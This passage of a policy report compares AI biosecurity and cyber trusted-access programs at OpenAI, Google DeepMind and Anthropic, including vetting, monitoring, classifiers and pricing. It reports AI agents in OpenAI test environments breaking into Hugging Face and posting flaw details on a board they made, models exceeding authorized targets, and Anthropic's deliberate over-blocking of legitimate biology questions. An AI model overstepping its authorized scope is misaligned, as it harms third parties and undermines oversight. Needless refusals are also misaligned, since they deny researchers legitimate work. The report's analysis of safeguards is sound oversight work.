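The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with Britain's public-health, animal-health and defense laboratories, so it could test detection tools on real samples. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its Gemini models, though this wording stops short of a promise. Basecamp Research, a British company, will share AI models built for biology.

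The Cabinet Office calls the laboratory the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organization. That is doubtful, because Valthos was founded for similar work in 2024, though as a private company.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement gave no director, site, start date or period for spending the public money. £100 million over two years would pay for a large laboratory, but over ten years it would be £10 million a year for staff, equipment and experiments.

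### What £100 million in credits is worth

As Stan stressed, the companies' share is not cash. The laboratory can't use OpenAI credits to hire a virologist or buy a DNA sequencer.

If the laboratory spent all £100 million on GPT-Rosalind-6 at list prices, it could produce about 29 million reports like the $4.50 one in the Lima example, assuming an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. Spread over 200 scientists and five years, that is about 80 reports per scientist every day, more than anyone could read. The laboratory would get more from automated work, such as analyzing sequencing data or designing proteins, and from the part of OpenAI's contribution that is raw computing power. The government did not say how large that part is.

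The value of the credits also depends on whether one measures OpenAI's cost or the laboratory's benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each £1 of credits costs OpenAI 40p to provide. The £100 million in credits then costs the company £40 million. Suppose also that the laboratory would have spent £20 million of a £100 million cash grant on OpenAI's services. The credits save it that £20 million. The remaining £80 million in credits lets it run analyses it would otherwise have skipped, but these are probably worth less than £80 million to it.

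The laboratory has good reasons to accept such a gift. Computing power can be scarce as well as expensive, and technical support from people who know the models could save the laboratory months. The gift also leaves more public money for work that software can't do. Access to GPT-Rosalind is a smaller part of the gift, since a government-backed biosecurity laboratory would probably qualify for it anyway.

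### Who controls the credits

The laboratory can choose its projects, but OpenAI sets the price of its models. Version 6 costs three times as much per token as version 5.5, so the same credits buy a third as many tokens. OpenAI also decides which models to offer, which requests they refuse and whether to suspend an account. If it retired a model during a two-year study, the laboratory might have to repeat earlier analyses on the replacement.

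The laboratory is better off with two suppliers because its scientists could try Anthropic's model if OpenAI's refused questions about a virus they needed to study. Switching would be easier if they wrote their software to work with either model, although that takes extra effort at the start.

There is also a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory will work with Britain's medicines regulator to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines". OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to companies that develop medicines, so it would be supplying a laboratory whose advice could affect those customers. The advice wouldn't necessarily be biased, but the laboratory should publish its agreements with both companies. A good agreement would fix prices for a set period, state when the credits expire, and require notice before a company withdraws a model. It should also let the laboratory publish unfavorable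 results about the models.

### If 10,000 people have access

*This illustration uses invented numbers.* Suppose access to GPT-Rosalind grows from 10 organizations to 200, with 50 users each. OpenAI verifies two people in each organization, the applicant and the person who accepts the terms. Every year, each user has a 1 in 2,000 chance of deliberately misusing the model or having their login stolen by someone who misuses it. Each user sends 20 requests per working day. The automated monitor flags one request in 1,000, and a specialist needs 15 minutes to review each flagged request.

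| | 10 organizations | 200 organizations |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 500 | 10,000 |
| People OpenAI verifies | 20 | 400 |
| People only their employer checks | 480 | 9,600 |
| Expected cases of misuse a year | 0.25 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one case in a year | 22% | over 99% |
| Flagged requests per working day | 10 | 200 |
| Specialist hours needed per working day | 2.5 | 50 |

OpenAI could reasonably hope for a year without misuse among 500 users, but among 10,000 it should expect some and plan to catch it, even though the average user is no more dangerous. Most cases would probably fall far short of an attempt to make a weapon, and most such attempts would fail for other reasons. The growth also brings twenty times as many people doing useful research.

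The safeguards that OpenAI listed for version 5.5 respond to growth in different ways.

Refusal training scales best because the model applies it to every request without extra staff. Automated monitoring also scales well, needing only more computing power. But all users share the same model and monitor, so if one person finds a wording that gets past both, it would probably work from the other 9,999 accounts too.

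Checking organizations is manageable because OpenAI would have to review 200 applicants instead of 10,000 people, but it would therefore learn little about most users. Each new organization brings its own administrators to manage access, so their number grows with the number of users, but their skill varies. The settings are easy to get wrong. OpenAI warns that switching GPT-Rosalind off in one of a user's roles does not block it if another role allows it. If one organization in 20 made that mistake, ten of the 200 could have unapproved people using the model.

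Specialist review is the hardest to scale. In the example, OpenAI would need six or seven full-time reviewers who understand biology to review the day's 200 flagged requests. Two reviewers could get through only 64. OpenAI could shorten the queue by making the monitor less sensitive, but it might then miss a dangerous request.

The access tiers can limit this problem. If 180 of the 200 organizations needed only the Discovery tier, 1,000 people would have Research access. OpenAI could have specialists focus first on those 1,000, who would have the more capable model, and rely more on automatic checks for the other 9,000, whom it already monitors more strictly. OpenAI also kept GPT-Rosalind-6 off by default in Enterprise workspaces for the first two weeks, which gave administrators time to choose users before anyone started using it.

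OpenAI could also verify every user's identity. It already has to decide whether tens of thousands of researchers are eligible for free ChatGPT, so a basic identity check on 10,000 GPT-Rosalind users should be practical. The check would let OpenAI recognize someone who lost access at one organization and later joined another, though it wouldn't reveal anyone's intentions.

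## OpenAI's restricted access to cyber models compared

OpenAI started a trusted-access program for cybersecurity, which checks individual users' identities, about ten weeks before it released GPT-Rosalind. That program has more users and more published results than the one in biology, so it is the best available guide to what biodefense might gain from the same approach. But the two fields differ enough that success in cybersecurity doesn't guarantee success in biodefense.

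### From a pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported fast progress on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into a system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on February 5, 2026. The company's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or a criminal who has pasted in someone else's code to attack it. Under the pilot, people who verified their identity could use the model for riskier security work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.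 The rules still banned stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

In August, OpenAI split the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models without some of the usual filters, for work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained to find flaws and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Red users might break into a client's server, with permission, to show what needs fixing.

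OpenAI released the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of Red customers on November 5. OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity, the same rating it gave GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is built on. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating meant that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reached only High in biology, so by its own ratings OpenAI is taking a bigger risk with its cyber customers than with its biology customers.

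The extra ability is real but varies by task. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor 32.1%, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Irregular, a security company that the system card names as an outside tester, found the model broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026). Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

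### The two programs side by side

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals, organizations, governments | Organizations, U.S. university labs, governments |
| Whose identity OpenAI checks | Every individual applicant | The people who apply and accept the terms for an organization |
| Refusals | Few in Red, many in Blue | Mainly malicious requests |
| Real-time blocking | Fewer filters in Blue; apparently some blocking for GPT-6 Cyber | None in GPT-Rosalind-5.5; unclear in GPT-Rosalind-6 |
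| Monitoring | Automated monitors; GPT-6 Cyber's API accepts only approved networks by default | Automated monitors, with specialist review where available |
| Newest model, per million tokens | $20 input, $100 output | $15 input, $75 output |
| Sponsorship | $1 billion, mostly for essential services | Free use for accepted developers, with no published total |
| Government access | Any verified body can get Blue | Approved missions only |

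Individuals applying for Daybreak must be at least 18, show a government ID and pass a "know-your-customer" check like the ones banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Organizations need an administrator to submit the application and separate approvals for Red and GPT-6 Cyber.

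The programmer at the nonprofit in Lima could therefore apply for Daybreak Blue as an individual, but the nonprofit would have to apply for GPT-Rosalind. This difference makes sense because many people who find software flaws work alone and volunteers maintain a lot of important software, while most biologists who need a restricted model belong to an institution.

Since September 1, individual Daybreak members have also needed a physical security key, which they plug into a laptop or tap against a phone. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* notes that a phishing email can't steal one. OpenAI leaves most login security for GPT-Rosalind to its customers, but it should consider requiring keys there too, since a key costs little and would protect a six-person nonprofit as well as it protects a drug company.

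OpenAI measured how much its cyber tiers change what its models will complete, using requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests. The same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red completed 95.0%.

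Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model had learned to refuse them anyway. In biology, the filters may sometimes matter more than the model's own refusals. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested rarely refused to help evade DNA screening once OpenAI had switched off its biological filters. A test like OpenAI's that used questions from real biodefense projects could show developers which safeguard is blocking their work.

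A model that refuses less isn't always more useful. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to the cyber model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI apparently still blocks some activity even for its most trusted cyber users, since *GPT‑6 Cyber* includes a section on "blocking high-risk activity". OpenAI also urges Daybreak customers to turn on a feature in Codex that reviews an agent's riskier actions before it carries them out. This review suits cybersecurity, where the harmful step is often a command on a computer. Software can't review the harmful step in most misuse of GPT-Rosalind, because the harm would usually come from what a person did after reading an answer.

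### A billion dollars for essential services

OpenAI initially committed $10 million to cyber defense. In September it committed $1 billion, which it wants recipients to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to groups such as water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The money covers "subsidized" access, training and technical support, so recipients may still have to pay part of the cost.

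By then, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, including some in law enforcement. OpenAI has not published a comparable total for Rosalind Biodefense.

Government bodies also have a larger part in the cyber program. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* listed CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute as independent evaluators of the April expansion. OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with cyber threats. The pilot gives public agencies and water systems Daybreak access, training and hands-on help. County health departments could use something similar because, like water utilities, they often have too few specialists to make use of a powerful model.

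### What defenders have achieved

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already released fixes for many of them. The researchers also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were new. A similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

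These numbers are impressive, but OpenAI's own staff did the work. The results show what the model can do when experts use it, but provide little evidence about what happens when OpenAI gives thousands of outsiders access.

Patch the Planet provides better evidence on that. In this project, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI published running totals on its *Daybreak* page in August and had updated them by November. The last row below is the number of issues minus the number of accepted patches.

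| | August 11, 2026 | November 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 | 65 |
| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 263 | 661 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 458 |
| Issues without an accepted patch | 715 | 1,427 |

Maintainers accepted 315 patches in less than three months, which benefits anyone who uses the software. But the project is finding possible flaws faster than people are fixing them, and the number of issues without an accepted patch has doubled. The backlog is probably smaller than 1,427, because some of those issues may be mistakes or duplicates and one patch can fix several.

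The totals also don't show how many of these flaws the maintainers would have fixed without AI, or how much the experts at Trail of Bits contributed. Other evidence is thinner. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional effort. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. It said teams used the support to develop patches and confirm fixes, but gave no numbers.

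The most useful lesson for biology is that OpenAI should count what outsiders choose to use. Accepted patches are a much better measure than accounts opened or flaws found, because an outsider has judged each patch worth using. Rosalind Biodefense could report how many DNA suppliers have adopted a sponsored developer's tool, or how many health departments use one every week, though the cyber totals can't be used to predict those numbers.

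### The Hugging Face breach

In its August and September announcements about Daybreak, OpenAI reported no misuse by an approved user. That is only mildly reassuring, because an approved user who attacked a real company could make the attack look like an authorized test.

The serious failure that OpenAI did report occurred in July, when AI agents in its own test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task the company had given them. The break-in had nothing to do with vetting. Two OpenAI employees later said that the agents had set up a message board and left information there about flaws they had found, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

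OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorized. To test this, it gave the model a hard task and placed easily hacked but off-limits services nearby. GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reported that OpenAI observed no violations when it added safety instructions. The true rate may still be above zero. For example, even after 1,000 runs without a violation, it could be as high as about 0.3%.

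An honest, well-vetted customer could therefore still cause an attack by accident. GPT-Rosalind poses less of this risk when it only answers questions and analyzes data. The risk would grow if a customer connected it to an automated laboratory like the one OpenAI and Ginkgo built around GPT-5, where the model could order experiments that no one intended.

### Patches and vaccines

Once written, a software fix can reach millions of computers within days at almost no cost. A vaccine takes much longer because it must first go through trials that software doesn't need, and then someone has to make, ship and inject every dose. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion within six months, which is enough time to fix a lot of software. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, Oxford's vaccine took slightly longer than six months to enter its efficacy trial.

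But many computers never get the fix. A water utility may depend on a controller whose maker stopped supporting it years ago, or be unable to shut down a pump for an update. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that such organizations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defenses. If a patch reaches 95% of two million devices, 100,000 remain open to attack, and the published patch can help attackers find the flaw.

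Herd immunity gives biological defense an advantage over cyber defense. A virus with an R₀ of 2 stops spreading once slightly more than half the population is immune, so a vaccine that blocks infection also protects people who never received it. Patching other machines doesn't protect an unpatched water controller in the same way, because an attacker can target it directly. It does help against computer worms, which spread from machine to machine much as a virus spreads between people.

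Testing is also easier with software than in biology. A researcher can attack a thousand copies of a program, see within minutes which attacks worked, and delete the copies, so a team can confirm 948 exploits. In Livermore's Omicron project, by contrast, the laboratory tested only one antibody design for every 300 or more that computers evaluated.

This contrast has exceptions. No one can safely try a thousand attacks on a working water plant, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a test can escape its test environment. Some biodefense work, meanwhile, is software. Developers can run a DNA screening tool against thousands of digital sequences without making any of them, then send an improved version to every customer. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA are therefore the partners most likely to repeat the cyber program's success. They also face its main weakness, since screening tools don't help when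 a supplier doesn't use them, much as patches don't help when no one installs them.

Finding an attack also helps defenders more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. A researcher who breaks into a program usually knows which code to change, which is the main reason for Daybreak Red, but a scientist who discovers how a virus could escape a vaccine still has to develop a better one. OpenAI doesn't offer a biological version of Red, and its ban on dangerous gain-of-function research rules out the closest equivalent.

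Livermore's work with AstraZeneca is nearly a counterexample, because the team learned what to strengthen by predicting how the virus might escape an antibody. But even that work produced promising leads rather than a drug doctors could use.

The two programs also differ in how quickly misuse could cause harm. Someone with a stolen Daybreak account could use an exploit within minutes, so OpenAI has good reason to require security keys and approved networks. Someone who misused GPT-Rosalind would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, which gives OpenAI more time to notice and warn the authorities. That makes the lack of real-time blocking in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 easier to defend, as long as someone reviews the flagged conversations promptly. But closing a biology user's account doesn't take back the answers they already have, whereas a software company can still patch a flaw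 after an attacker has learned about it.

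## Biodefense access at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A team that OpenAI denies access to GPT-Rosalind can try two of OpenAI's largest rivals. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shares existing models and tools with trusted partners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers everyone its strongest model with strict biology safeguards, and offers vetted organizations the same model with looser ones.

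### Google DeepMind's bioresilience program

On July 16, 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-design company, announced a joint program on what they call bioresilience. The program aims to keep people from misusing the companies' models and to help governments and scientists use the same technology against outbreaks, according to Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). DeepMind counted more than 15 partnerships over the previous 12 months with government bodies, biosecurity organizations and research groups, but didn't name them in the announcement. Some of these partners may be helping to prevent misuse rather than using the models for defense, so the figure isn't comparable with a count of GPT-Rosalind users.

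| Tool | Intended use | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated material | Helping DNA suppliers spot risky AI-designed sequences | DeepMind is adapting it to biology |
| AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms | Making metagenomic sequencing cheaper and faster | Offered as a current ability |
| AlphaGenome and protein-function tools | Identifying pathogens from sequence data | DeepMind is exploring it |
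| DeepMind's latest AI systems | Designing vaccines and other countermeasures | Open to trusted researchers |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine | Designing countermeasures during new outbreaks | Isomorphic has set up a unit |

Isomorphic's offer differs most from OpenAI's. The company's own unit runs the engine to support governments and nonprofits, so Isomorphic may not have to trust outsiders with it. But the unit can take on only as many projects as its staff can handle, and in a large outbreak many governments would ask for help at once.

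AlphaEvolve could help with wastewater monitoring, where metagenomic sequencing is useful but expensive. The savings depend on how much of the cost is computing. If computing made up 20% of the cost of a sample, an algorithm that ran twice as fast would cut the total by only 10%.

SynthID could prompt a DNA supplier to look more closely at a sequence that resembles nothing on its list. But it would mark only sequences from models that use it, and the mark would show that AI designed a sequence but not whether it is dangerous.

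### What Google means by "low-risk"

Google's safety framework classes access for these trusted partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. The label is partly justified, because a thousand vetted partners are less likely to include an attacker than a hundred million members of the public. But partners use an equally capable model, and anyone who steals a partner's login gets the same capabilities. Whether the risk is low therefore depends on how well partners protect their accounts and how closely Google monitors them. DeepMind lists monitoring among its safety measures, but its announcement does not explain how it monitors partners.

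Google also judges its models to be less dangerous than OpenAI and Anthropic judge theirs. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that its models had not reached a "critical capability level", the point at which Google would not launch a model without suitable mitigations. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology. In August, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

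All three could be right, since they tested different models against different thresholds. But the ratings alone don't show whether Google's models are weaker in biology or its threshold is higher.

### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers the Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

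Fable's biology safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for restricted requests and harmful answers. When a classifier detected restricted biology in a Fable 5 conversation, the system sent the question to a less capable model, Opus 5, to answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It reduced the help available to people developing vaccines as well as to people trying to make weapons.

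OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra biology training and trained it to refuse less. Anthropic's approach has a practical advantage for defenders because approved Mythos users get its newest general model, whereas OpenAI's general models improved a lot within months of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's release. But Anthropic's approach also relies heavily on classifiers, so someone who gets past them reaches the same model that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted organizations.

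The safeguards reduce performance only slightly across science as a whole. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks reported on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The reduction is probably larger in biology. Anthropic published a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) on designing proteins that bind a target, but not for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so a protein-design laboratory might do nearly as well with looser access to Opus as with Mythos.

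Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for both Fable and Mythos. If every model used the same number of tokens, the Lima nonprofit's virus report would cost $2.40 with either, $1.50 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and $4.50 with GPT-Rosalind-6.

Privacy may matter more than price to a company with unpublished vaccine designs. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It plans to offer a system that runs those checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Eligible cybersecurity customers can keep their existing zero-retention arrangements until then, but Anthropic mentions no exception for biologists.

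### What researchers complained about

Anthropic's first attempt at these safeguards was much less targeted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, AI researchers objected that biology and chemistry questions were rerouted to an earlier model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that private-sector researchers complained that the biology limits were too strict.

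Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the launch for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

The company's problem was that ordinary medical research can look dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks every question about toxins would hinder such work.

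On August 7, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The change mainly helped people with everyday health questions, students and healthcare professionals. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist at a vaccine company might therefore have noticed little difference.

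The 85% figure also measures only the drop in how often the safeguard triggered. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give the share of dangerous requests that gets through. Outsiders need both numbers to judge the change, because a classifier that missed more dangerous requests would also produce fewer fallbacks.

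### How the three developers differ

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Approved organizations, U.S. university labs, selected governments | Trusted partners in government, research and biosecurity | Vetted life-sciences organizations |
| Who pays | Customers, or OpenAI for sponsored developers and academic labs | Not stated in the July announcement | Customers, with separate free credits for some scientists |
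| Separate model | Yes, with extra biology training | No new model announced; existing general and biology models | No, the same model as Fable |
| What remains off limits | Malicious requests and dangerous gain-of-function research | No list in the July announcement | Weapons work and altering agents to change how harmful they are |
| What it has published | Model test scores and partners' plans | Number of partnerships and intended uses | Model test scores and protein-design research |

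Anthropic mostly keeps its financial support for scientists separate from any loosening of safeguards. Its AI for Science program has given researchers free credits since May 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. In October, its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) highlighted 20 foundations, institutions and research groups.

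Free credits don't necessarily include access to Mythos. In a grant program for rare-disease research, Anthropic offered credits for generally available models, with possible exemptions for projects that its biology classifiers might block. Anthropic says the rules of AI for Science also require a biosecurity assessment of applications. The nonprofit in Lima might therefore have to apply separately for credits and Mythos, while Rosalind Biodefense handles credits and model access in one application.

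The rules on research differ too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans modifying, designing or testing biological agents to adjust their transmissibility or resistance to detection, among other properties. Unlike OpenAI's gain-of-function exclusion, the ban doesn't depend on how significant the consequences could be, so it seems to rule out the Lima team's idea of challenging its own test with a harder-to-detect virus. But Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers, so a national laboratory could get permission that the nonprofit couldn't.

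The three companies have published more about what their models can do than about what defenders have done with them. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times faster on average. Anthropic released the improved code and announced a protein-design competition that will test more than 5,000 designs in the laboratory, which should provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's own predictions. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that finds and ranks possible antimicrobial peptides (short proteins that kill microbes) within hours. Both companies' work could help with countermeasures, but these are research tools for scientists generally and don't show what either company's biodefense partners have achieved.

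### Three companies, three applications

The nonprofit in Lima, like the British laboratory, has good reason to want more than one supplier. Mythos 5, for instance, was unavailable for a time. After export controls on it ended, Anthropic restored access, with the U.S. government's approval, to a set of U.S. organizations, which would not have included a group in Peru.

Each company judges its own applicants. If an application took 40 hours of staff time, applying to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would take 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for one person. Large institutions have staff for this. A group of six has to use the same documents to persuade each company that it is genuine. The British laboratory doesn't have to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among its backers.

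Separate decisions can also protect honest applicants. If each company wrongly refused 20% of them, and the errors were independent, all three would refuse only 0.8%. But dishonest applicants also get three chances to be approved.

If three companies wrongly admit 2%, 5% and 20% of dishonest applicants, and their errors are independent, a dishonest applicant who tries all three has about a 25% chance of getting into at least one. Halving the error rates of the two stricter companies lowers that chance only to about 23%, while halving the least strict company's rate lowers it to about 16%. Improving the weakest check therefore reduces the risk more than perfecting the strictest one. In practice the errors would overlap, because forged papers that fool one company will often fool another, but the weakest check would still matter most.

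David Relman, a Stanford professor who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "we have a massive collective-action problem in front of us". He was speaking about AI and biological risk in general, but the description also fits vetting. A company that checks applicants more strictly bears the cost and may lose customers, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. Much of that benefit disappears if a rival accepts the applicants the company refused.

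Anthropic bans people from using another account to get around a suspension, but that rule covers only its own services, and OpenAI and Google don't learn from it whom Anthropic has expelled. The shared list of expelled users that Feldman and colleagues propose would help, as long as the companies limited it to confirmed misuse. Listing every refusal would be a mistake, because OpenAI may refuse a group whose members aren't dangerous over a weak proposal or poor login security.

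### A joint standards body?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI a few days before the bioresilience announcement. AI companies would fund the body and technical experts would staff it, but it would answer to the U.S. government, according to Axios. Owen Larter, who works on AI policy at DeepMind, said the leading laboratories already agree on the need for rigorous testing before release.

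Such a body could make the three companies' risk ratings comparable by running the same biology tests on every model. But the proposal, as Axios describes it, concerns oversight of models, so it wouldn't necessarily determine who may use them. The body would also oversee American developers without any obvious authority over those elsewhere.

A joint body could do part of the vetting. It would confirm once that an organization exists, who runs it and how it protects its accounts, and each developer would then judge the proposed project. The Lima nonprofit would submit its documents once and write three short proposals. But one mistake by the body would help an impostor seeking access at all three companies, so it would have to check more carefully than any of them does alone, and developers would still need to monitor what approved users do.

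## Does giving defenders access lower biological risk?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all give vetted biologists more help than they give the public. OpenAI explained why it thinks this makes people safer in its action plan of June 4, 2026. OpenAI did not set the case out step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. Biological capability will keep spreading, whatever OpenAI does.
2. Defenders who get it early can turn it into working defenses.
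3. Vetting keeps misuse by approved users low.
4. Early access for defenders therefore lowers total risk.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If capability spreads but defenders can't build anything useful with it, they gain nothing from early access. If they can, but vetting fails badly, the harm could outweigh the benefit.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in 2002. He argued that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology but can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, the world is safer if a vaccine arrives before the weapon it protects against.

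Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a slogan, "d/acc", in a 2023 essay. He wanted to speed up technologies that favor defense, such as those that clean indoor air. The "d" stood for both defense and decentralization, because he distrusted safety plans that put a few companies or governments in charge.

OpenAI's defensive acceleration keeps the first half of this idea but drops much of the second, because one company holds the model and chooses who may use it. OpenAI has a good reason to restrict access. Buterin's air filters are defensive whoever owns them, but GPT-Rosalind is defensive only as long as nearly all its users are defenders, so OpenAI's approach depends on vetting.

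### Has the capability already spread?

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as someone with bad intentions might. These copies still did worse than o3, which was below the High threshold.

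Open models have improved a lot since then. Tests by the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it. CAISI found that it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, which suggests it blocks some. The difference between these findings hardly matters, because people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. OpenAI's July tests of leading Chinese models had similar results, but OpenAI competes with the companies it was criticizing, so the CAISI and SaferAI results are better evidence.

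Open models can also operate specialized biology software. The July 5 issue of the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a RAND study of AI agents using such software, in which the open model GLM-5.1 was the most successful. That ranking overstates its relative ability, however, because Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks.

Some evidence points the other way. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, completed none of 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software attack in a government test, while leading American models averaged 20, according to the July 26 issue of *Five Things* (2026). The test covered cybersecurity, but it shows that an open model can look close to the best models overall and still fail at the hardest tasks, which could also be true in biology.

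On balance, the first premise looks right. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites the computer scientist Ion Stoica's view that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities once models are freely available.

But defenders can download these models too. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested several models on a question about removing human material from patient samples so that a laboratory can find the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert scored the answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% each, and the DeepSeek answer cost five cents. This was only one question, but the same problem has come up in cybersecurity. Hall reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated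 with a Chinese open-weight model because American models had refused to analyze some of the malicious code.

This is a problem for OpenAI's argument, because if a free model can do the same work, access to GPT-Rosalind adds little defense as well as little risk. Defenders gain a lead that may last only a few months, which is long enough for a team to finish a piece of DNA-screening software but not to take a vaccine through trials.

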